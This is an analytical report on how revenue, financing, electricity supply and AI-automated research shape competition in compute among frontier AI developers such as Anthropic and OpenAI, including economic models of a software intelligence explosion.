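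Having less compute did not keep Anthropic behind OpenAI in sales. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. Epoch AI called its forecasting method aggressive, but the forecast turned out to be about right. OpenAI put its revenue at around $2 billion a month at the end of March. Anthropic averaged nearly $4 billion a month in the second quarter, which OpenAI could have matched only by almost doubling its sales immediately. The companies may count sales through cloud partners differently, which could shrink the gap but probably not close it.

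This is good evidence against the idea that the developer with the most compute automatically wins the customers. It is weaker evidence about very large gaps in compute, because OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic when the year began. OpenAI also spends part of its compute on people who use ChatGPT for free, so its lower revenue doesn't mean it got less use out of its chips.

Capacity then moved to the developer with the demand, which is evidence for the loop. The clearest example is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2, according to the investment site inter.capital. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium.

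Anthropic kept expanding the arrangement until October, and at full delivery it will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX depends on Anthropic in turn. It reported that one customer brought in $5.03 billion in the third quarter, 34.5% of its revenue, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. The $5.03 billion nearly matches Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute, though neither company has confirmed that the two figures refer to the same payments.

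The rental also shortens the loop between revenue and compute. A new data center takes around two years to build, but Anthropic used its lead in demand to get working chips within months, because a rival had already installed them. If leaders can regularly rent from rivals, an advantage can compound much faster than construction times suggest.

The compute Anthropic gets from SpaceX can also disappear quickly. Either company can give notice on one of the agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March. Notice given at the start of January would end the first agreement by early April. SpaceX might want the chips back for its own models, or for a customer who pays more. Much of Anthropic's planned replacement capacity would not be ready by then.

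### Suppliers finance several rivals at once

The companies that supply compute also help developers pay for it. In April 2026 Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, committed another $25 billion of equity, $20 billion of which depends on milestones. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics chips, is investing up to $5 billion alongside an order for 2 GW of its chips, according to the trade site Forkast. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom for Anthropic's infrastructure, and $20 billion from Google.

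Deals like these let a developer get compute before it has earned the money to pay for it. That speeds up the loop for a developer that suppliers believe in. It also makes compute depend less on sales, because a supplier may finance a developer that is behind. AMD, for example, needs large customers to show that its chips can replace Nvidia's, and it can't wait to see which developer wins.

Most suppliers have ties to more than one developer. Amazon and Google both rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft owns shares in both. A cloud company with such ties earns money whichever developer is ahead. It also has a reason to keep more than one in business, since a single dominant customer could push down its prices or build its own data centers. This incentive may be one of the more important forces keeping one developer from pulling far ahead, although suppliers are acting in their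 own interest and haven't promised to continue.

Those interests could change. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it, might put their own need for compute first, and could learn about its business from supplying it. To depend on them less, the company has started Anthropic Direct, under which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic takes five-year leases on the chips inside. Global Data Center Hub counted $321.4 billion of leases that had been signed but had not started by the end of June. Other companies borrow to build that capacity, and their lenders rely on Anthropic's promise to pay.

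### When investors and lenders pull back

A chain of borrowing like this works as long as lenders expect AI revenue to keep growing. In October 2026, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among lenders. Later that month Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies with no substantial revenue apart from AI data centers. Musk competes with those companies to sell compute, but bond prices are consistent with his claim. By mid-November investors wanted a yield of around 15% to hold unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, one of Anthropic's suppliers. Nvidia, which had been helping such companies, said its support would be "disciplined and selective".

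Shares fell too. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centers.

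Two weeks after that drop, Anthropic's share sale raised about $81.3 billion. Existing shareholders could sell in the same offering, so some of the money may have gone to them rather than the company. Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it has to pay suppliers over the following year. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's buildout to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

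Hoffman and Hutcheson can both be right, because they are mostly looking at different companies. The leading developers can still raise money, but the smaller companies that build for them increasingly can't. Anthropic is exposed to this problem through its partners. Its uncertain contracts with Lambda and Nscale, shown in the table, total $79.5 billion, about 9% of its commitments. It warned investors that if its partners lose their financing, contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all.

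Tight credit probably strengthens the loop between revenue and compute as long as customers keep coming. A developer with cash can take over capacity that weaker buyers give up, and it faces fewer bidders for the next chips. If customers leave, the loop reverses, because the developer must still pay for the compute it contracted to buy. Anthropic would still owe the three large cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, and investors would be less willing to cover the shortfall.

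### What it costs to enter

A large campus now costs more than almost any startup can raise. In June 2026, Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom were seeking about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with a little over 1 GW of computing capacity, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). At that price, a 5 GW campus would cost around $175 billion. If developers need campuses like that to compete at the frontier, only those with huge revenue or a rich parent company can do so.

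Developers can rent compute, which weakens this argument. Anthropic reached the frontier on other companies' chips. But it started early, when OpenAI had only 0.2 GW (at the end of 2023), so a newcomer with a few hundred million dollars could do research on something like the leader's scale. The $433 million Anthropic spent on compute in 2023 would now cover about four days of its compute spending.

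Investors will now fund newer laboratories for their talented people, without waiting for revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised $3 billion by April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, and neither company had much to sell when it raised the money.

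OpenAI's $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 paid for about 1.2 GW on average, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt for a year. At that rate, the startup could rent a little over 0.2 GW for one year if it spent all $3 billion on compute. That is about what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, and less than 5% of what Anthropic expects to have by the end of 2026. It is enough for serious research and perhaps for a very good specialised model, but not for training and serving a general model at the leaders' scale.

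So the cost of a campus makes it hard for new laboratories to grow to the leaders' size, though it doesn't keep them from starting. Smaller companies can survive for some time. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, and they are still developing competitive models. Meta, which can pay for chips with its advertising revenue, is spending heavily to catch up.

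A startup without such a parent has to do roughly what Anthropic did, which was to build a good model on a small rented fleet and then use the revenue to pay for a bigger one. This has become harder in 2026 because rental prices have risen, the leaders have signed long contracts for much of the new capacity, and the smaller cloud companies a startup might otherwise rent from are struggling to borrow.

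## How electricity limits the chips a developer can run

A developer with enough money can buy chips in about half a year but may wait several years for the electricity to run them. A rival that arranged its electricity earlier can stay ahead in the meantime, even if it earns less. How much scarce electricity helps a leader depends on how long the wait is, how much it costs, and whether money can shorten it.

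### From the power plant to the chip

Electricity for a data center travels from a power plant over high-voltage lines to a substation near the site. Large transformers there lower the voltage, and switchgear divides the power among the buildings and can disconnect a faulty circuit. Inside the buildings, batteries cover short interruptions, and smaller transformers and converters lower the voltage again for the servers.

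Cooling takes part of a site's power. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the best large sites draw 1.1 to 1.2 watts for each watt that reaches the computing equipment, while older ones draw 1.5 to 1.7. With the same grid connection, a site at 1.2 can run a third more servers than a site at 1.6.

Developers can work on several steps at once, so the slowest step usually determines when they finish. The table combines figures from the IEA and Epoch AI with two analyses of the American market, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* and *US Grid Constraints* by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026).

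| Step | Time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a gas power plant | at least 4 years, up to 6 for the most efficient type | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Getting a large gas turbine | 3–4 years, or about 5 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues; IEA |
| Connecting to the grid | up to 7 years in the United States, 5–10 in many places | Cleanview; IEA |
| Getting large transformers | 2–3 years, or 3–4 | IEA; Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
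| Building the data center | 1–2 years | IEA |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year | Epoch AI |

In the United States, where most AI chips are, the scarcest item in 2026 was probably firm capacity, the generation a grid operator can count on when demand peaks. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for 2028/29 had ended 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, even though the price had reached the legal cap. Utility Dive reported that the auction drew only about 525 MW of new resources, less than the previous auction had. Even a price above the cap could hardly have produced many new gas plants in the two years that remained.

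The American grid added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to government data that Parekh cites, but grid operators can't count on all of it when demand peaks. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid to add barely 15 GW a year of firm capacity, the kind operators can count on, because solar farms produce little during the evening peak and short-duration batteries help less as their number grows. They estimate that the country's spare firm capacity will run out by 2027. Anthropic's planned growth for 2027, 4.5 GW, would take almost a third of a year's firm additions if all of it were in the United States and on the grid.

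In Texas, companies have asked for more than five times as much power as the state's record peak demand of 85.5 GW. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) counted more than 438 GW of connection requests by mid-2026, nearly 90% from data centers. The queue held 63 GW at the end of 2024. Most of these projects will never be built, since a company could join the queue by filling in a form, as ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reported. But the grid operator still had to study the requests one at a time, which slowed the serious projects too.

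ERCOT planned to study projects in groups instead, starting in July with a group called Batch Zero. On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, which had reached 474 GW by then. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT delayed the study. About 300 large data centers were in the process. According to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), ERCOT expected its checks to take several months but less than nine, so they could run into the spring of 2027.

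High-speed memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, is also in short supply. The IEA reports that factories can make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. SemiAnalysis expects American data centers of all kinds to grow by 21 GW in 2026. If both figures are about right, developers with enough power would soon be waiting for chips.

### How many chips a gigawatt can run

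Better chips get more computing out of a limited power supply. Comparing the power capacity that Friar published for OpenAI with Epoch AI's estimates of the company's compute shows how much more.

| End of year | Power | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Compute per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

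Power grew 9.5-fold in two years and compute about 17-fold, so compute per gigawatt rose about 1.8-fold, or roughly a third a year. The IEA finds that the computing power per watt of leading AI chips has risen by 30–40% a year over the past decade. Epoch AI had to assume which Nvidia chips OpenAI was using, so the two figures aren't independent, but their agreement shows that the assumption was reasonable.

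At this rate, a developer that always ran the latest chips but got no new power would need about two and a half years to double its compute. To quadruple its compute in one year, it would also have to triple its power. Chips are unlikely to improve fast enough to remove that need soon, because efficiency gains are gradually slowing, according to the IEA.

Replacing old chips is also difficult. A new advanced AI data center costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, mostly for computing equipment, and an old building may not be able to cool the replacements. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that AI servers packed 11 times as much power into the same space in 2025 as in 2020, and forecasts another fourfold increase by 2027. A company with an old, well-connected site may therefore have to rebuild much of it.

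Developers can also design chips for their own models. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it would help research mainly by letting OpenAI serve customers with less power.

### What a six-month delay costs

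Suppose two developers follow the same path, quadrupling their compute every year, but one gets all its power six months later. Compute doubles every six months at this rate, so the late developer always has half as much as the other. If the first developer starts with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it has about 3.5 million six months later, when the late developer has just reached 1.74 million.

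The table gives the late developer's compute as a share of the punctual one's.

| Delay | Compute doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 76% | 71% |
| 6 months | 71% | 58% | 50% |
| 12 months | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The same delay puts a developer further behind when the industry grows faster, but the effect doesn't compound by itself. The late developer stays at 50% until something else changes, and that percentage would rise if growth slowed. In the example, the entire fleet is late, whereas most real delays affect one site. If a developer planned to go from 2 GW to 6 GW in a year and one 1 GW site missed the date, it would end the year with 5 GW, or five-sixths of its planned capacity.

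Delay also costs revenue. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, also for SemiAnalysis, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put the price of a power plant for a 1 GW data center at about $5 billion. They calculate that a developer could earn this back in 20 days, because selling inference can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year.

That looks much too high for a whole fleet, because part of it does research or serves free users. OpenAI's revenue was close to $10 billion a year per gigawatt at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the plant costs six months of revenue instead of 20 days. This is still a good deal for a developer that would otherwise wait a year or more, especially if it is already paying for chips that sit idle and lose value as better ones come out.

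### Building power plants next to the chips

Many developers have stopped waiting for a grid connection and are powering their data centers with on-site generators. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the electricity doesn't pass through the meter between the site and the grid. xAI showed that this could work when it started Colossus 1 in Memphis with more than 400 MW of on-site gas turbines. It removed some of them when a 150 MW grid connection became available. Most developers similarly plan to rely on their own generators until they can connect to the grid.

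Engines and turbines break down and need maintenance, so a site without a grid connection needs spares. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators to be as reliable as one on the grid. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, fits that range. According to Holbrook and colleagues, it has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, which together can generate over 2.1 GW.

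On-site power costs more than grid power, but the difference is small next to the cost of the chips. The IEA estimates that on-site power costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour with turbines that are available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. A 1 GW data center running at an average of 70% of capacity uses about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so generating its own power instead of buying it at $60 would add $0.7–1.0 billion to its annual bill. That is 6–8% of the roughly $13 billion a year that OpenAI paid per gigawatt in 2025.

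Getting the equipment is harder than paying for it. Holbrook and colleagues report that the earliest open delivery slots for turbines are now after 2030, partly because utilities want the same machines. In one resale, the buyer of an earlier slot paid 16% above the original price, or 46% above it with all costs included. Developers have turned to smaller piston engines, which utilities rarely buy, and to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Fuel cells emit much less smog-causing pollution, so permits for them are easier to get.

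Sites that generate their own power also need batteries or something similar. When thousands of chips start or finish a step of training together, their power use suddenly rises or falls. The IEA describes a block of training servers that went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a typical gas turbine takes around five minutes to reach full output. At Colossus 1 these swings put so much strain on the turbines that xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them.

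Some developers save time and money by accepting more power outages. Data centers traditionally aim to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outages a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centers aim for 99%, which allows about 88 hours a year, and have no backup generators. That saves around $1 billion per gigawatt.

A developer can also rent many small sites that already have power. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for facilities of 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt projects are under construction, according to Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. A developer would need 33 to 50 of these sites to get 1 GW. These sites probably suit inference better than a large training run, which works best when the chips are close together.

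Analysts disagree about how widely data centers will use on-site power. Holbrook and colleagues count firm orders for 75 GW of on-site power equipment for AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. After setting aside the spare capacity that the IEA considers necessary, that equipment would power 44 to 58 GW of data centers. The IEA itself expects on-site gas to supply only 9 to 20 GW of demand by 2030, and doubts that building on-site power is always faster than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA used satellite images from February 2026, when builders had not started work on 75% of the capacity it was tracking.

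The two estimates measure different things, since a company can order engines long before it has a permit, a pipeline or a tenant. The IEA's forecast is also older than the latest orders. SemiAnalysis sells its data to companies in this market and has been predicting the boom for a year, so its optimism deserves some caution. Even SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American data centers at the end of 2026.

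Most of this power comes from gas. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, estimates that electricity for Anthropic's data centers will cause 17 to 38 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028, compared with 31 million from all of California's power plants in 2024. The group assumes that gas and coal plants will meet the extra demand on the grid, because wind and solar farms already produce as much as they can. That is reasonable for the next few years, but it would overstate the emissions if Anthropic paid for new clean power. Most of the on-site plants planned for Anthropic would emit more carbon dioxide than an efficient power station, because their simple turbines and engines burn more gas for the same electricity.

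Electricity limits give developers little financial reason to slow down. In the model in *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a developer keeps pursuing the most capable AI, even on fossil power, as long as the value of better AI grows at least as fast as the energy it requires.

### Delays and local opposition

Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, shows that a project can be delayed even if it avoids the grid. It is supposed to have 1.3 GW of computing equipment and no grid connection. In November 2025 the developer applied for permits for two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons a year of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, the limit above which federal rules require a much longer review. The state received more than 7,000 public comments and decided to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to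 fuel cells, which cut the planned emissions by about 92%.

The new design also faced delays. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the permit process in August and refused in September to let it resume. The pipeline was due in August but didn't yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

Developers that wait for grid power have similar problems. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then postpones delivery to 2029 because transformers or circuit breakers aren't available. The utility often pays no penalty. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

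Opposition from residents is growing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area. In a Pew survey from the summer, 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. People don't always act on what they tell pollsters, but local officials can block a project, and Abbott's audit shows that even a governor who has welcomed industry can become cautious.

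Opponents or officials blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by the IEA. At the IEA's cost per gigawatt for advanced AI data centers, that is a little over 2 GW. Some of these projects were only delayed, and a company that loses one site can often move to another. SemiAnalysis argues that reports of delays are often overblown, and its forecast of 21 GW of new American capacity in 2026 already allows for delays. So far, opposition and equipment shortages seem to have slowed the buildout without stopping it. In November 2026 the largest operating site on Epoch AI's list, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, was drawing about 1 GW.

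### Bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A developer that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. At $3 billion it needs a new data center, which takes one to two years, and at $10–30 billion it may need a very large site with its own power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, it needs so many chips that somebody has to build a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

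These delays add up because investors don't want to commit a trillion dollars at once. They would rather fund one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each expansion is larger than the last and takes longer to build, so investors wait longer to see its returns. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute, and the trend pointed to a trillion-dollar fleet around 2030. Because of the growing delays, Epoch AI expected it around 2035 instead.

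Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large as it estimates. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, for example, and developers can start on permits before they have all the money. The slowdown hadn't appeared by the end of 2025, since OpenAI's power tripled that year, as it had the year before. Anthropic has also signed contracts for 2027 and 2028 before knowing what its 2026 capacity will earn, which Epoch AI thought investors would avoid. But lenders became more cautious in late 2026, so Epoch AI may still be right about investors, though at a larger scale than it expected.

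Longer lead times would weaken the reinforcing loop between revenue and compute, even if each round still increased the leader's advantage. If each round multiplied that advantage by 1.2, it would double in seven or eight years with two-year rounds, but would take more than eleven years with three-year rounds. Followers far behind the leader would also wait less time than the leader, because they could still expand with ordinary data centers when the leader needed new power plants or chip factories. This wouldn't help OpenAI or Anthropic against each other, since they build at about the same scale.

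### Who gains when power is scarce

While power is scarce, whoever already has a site with a working connection has an advantage for the next year or two, because nobody can create many more of these sites in that time at any price. Texas is making the advantage of an early start official, since Batch Zero is for projects that already have land and financing. SpaceX benefited from already having a powered site when it rented out Colossus 1.

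That example also shows how a developer with customers can get around the problem by renting a site. The developer that earns the most from each gigawatt can offer the highest rent, so scarcity makes the site's owner richer, but the leader still gets the compute. This works less well when the owner is a rival that wants the site for its own models, as Google or Meta might.

Over three or four years, money matters more. Utilities now ask for large deposits, guarantees or long-term payments before they build the infrastructure to supply a data center. In 2026, the data center company Switch arranged a multi-billion-dollar credit facility to back such commitments. On-site power costs about $5 billion per gigawatt. A newcomer will struggle to afford either option, while a leading developer can afford both and can also pay to get turbines sooner.

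But several companies are rich enough to do this. In November 2026 the three largest operating sites on Epoch AI's list served Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI, with Anthropic using two of them. Scarce power therefore probably helps the top few developers against everyone else much more than it helps the leader against the runner-up. It may even help the runner-up, because a leader that suddenly earns more can't turn all of the money into working chips for a couple of years, and its rival's contracted sites will also come online in that time.

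This would change if one developer secured most of the new firm power several years in advance, or if the owners of powered sites stopped renting to rivals. Until then, a leader that can't get more electricity quickly has to seek an advantage in how it uses the chips it can already run.

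## How AI research done by AI turns compute into faster progress

A developer can get more out of the chips it has by letting AI do part of its research. A researcher can now describe an experiment to a coding agent, a model that independently writes the code, runs it on some of the company's chips, watches for errors and reports the results. If the experiment finds a better training method, the next model will be more capable for the same compute and can do more of the next round of research.

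AI research done by AI needs compute to run both the experiments and the agents, so a developer can turn compute into research labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a July 2026 announcement in which OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At that rate, one researcher would use almost $6 million worth of agents over 250 working days.

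People still direct the work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, while OpenAI's staff set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Three loops that turn at different speeds

AI can also help design chips and, with robots, make them. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats these as separate feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Its estimates, which it calls very rough, are in the table. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

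| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About a million-fold |
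| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold |

The software loop will probably start first, because the work is entirely digital and developers can collect the training data for it from their own staff. One developer can also run it mostly by itself, whereas better chip designs pass through suppliers that sell to several rivals, so their benefits spread more widely. Forethought expects robot-run chip factories to favor places with a strong industrial base, such as China.

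A loop accelerates if doubling the research put into it more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the AI workforce grows in step with software efficiency, then at 1.2 each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. If the first takes three months, ten doublings (roughly a thousand-fold improvement) take 19 months, instead of 30 at a constant pace. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the one before, and the loop soon stalls.

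This arithmetic assumes that more labor is enough to speed up progress. If researchers also need more compute to test their ideas, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists describe this problem with a production function, a formula for how much a given mix of inputs produces. The usual version in this debate is:

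R = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

R is the pace of research progress, K is research compute, and L is research labor from people and AI together. The parameter a sets the weight of compute, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. R, K and L all start at 1, which represents today's level.

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If it is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer minimizing its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher. If it is 0.5, the developer will use only 0.5% more. The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one, and complements are of little use without each other.

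If a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and compute stays at 1, the formula becomes (0.5 + 0.5L^−0.2)^−5. As labor grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 0.5^−5, or 32. So progress can become at most 32 times as fast, however many researchers the developer adds and however clever they are. Only more compute raises this limit, and doubling compute doubles it.

The table gives the pace of progress with compute fixed and a = 0.5.

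| Research labor | r = −0.4 (elasticity 0.71) | r = −0.2 (0.83) | r = 0 (1) | r = 0.5 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 3.9× | 6.0× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000× | 4.9× | 10.4× | 32× | 266× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At r = 0, the formula becomes the square root of the product of K and L, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. The pace no longer has a ceiling, but with compute fixed, raising it tenfold still takes a hundred times the labor. When r is above zero, labor can replace compute, and with enough labor, the pace rises almost in proportion to labor alone.

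Researchers at Epoch AI have used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. They took an elasticity of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for American factories. That gives an r of about −0.4 and limits the pace of progress to only about six times today's.

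Even a high ceiling doesn't guarantee acceleration, because good ideas get harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines the two problems in one equation. In it, the quality of a developer's algorithms, A, grows at the rate θ × A^φ × R^λ, where θ is a constant, φ measures whether improvements get easier or harder as A rises, and λ is below one if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

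If labor and compute are complements, R hits its ceiling, and growth explodes only if φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then cause an explosion. If the two are substitutes, growth explodes when φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. When the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, the condition is φ + (1 − a)λ > 1. Whether a developer can reach explosive progress through automation without more chips therefore depends heavily on this elasticity.

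### Opposite estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at frontier AI companies. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the past decade. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute.

They collected yearly data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2023–2024). The regressions use 27 company-years, although the years listed add up to 25. For each company-year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, both in logarithms, and allowed for lasting differences between companies. The slope of the fitted line, which is the elasticity, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.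 When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. By this estimate, labor and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest model. A unit of compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still moved spending from people to compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments.

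To estimate this version, Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the regression, and the elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no gain. Data from the same companies and years therefore imply either no ceiling on the gains from labor alone or no gains from it, depending on how one counts compute.

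| Data or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to predict the price ratio | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as similar, but one differs somewhat. With the different compute prices, the first specification gives an elasticity of 0.89, which is below one and would make labor and compute complements in both specifications. In practice, an elasticity of 0.89 is close to having no bottleneck, since at a = 0.5 the ceiling is more than 300 times today's pace.

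The most important data are weak, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1 to 3 in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the error wouldn't matter, but the ratio probably varied. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took more than twice as large a share of research spending at MiniMax as at OpenAI.

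The assumption weakens the second specification most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. It also puts the training compute series on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why this version fits the data almost perfectly.

Whitfill and Wu list several other problems. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. They also treat all labor as alike, so a faster or more insightful researcher counts the same as any other. One argument for the second specification is that training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate if the first were right. But given how they built the data, I wouldn't put much weight on either number, and a wide range of elasticities is still worth taking seriously.

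Nobody seems to have re-estimated the elasticity with data from 2025 and 2026, when AI began to do a substantial share of the research. Two theoretical papers from 2026 show what else such an estimate would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done. More efficient AI does its existing tasks with fewer resources, while more capable AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

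*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies three effects: the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, of those capabilities on research effort, and of that effort on the algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one. There is almost no evidence on the second effect. As an illustration, the paper calculates that Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

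### The reply to the bottleneck argument

The most detailed reply to Epoch AI's argument is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. Davidson accepts the formula but doubts that an elasticity estimated from factory data applies to AI research. Factory data typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

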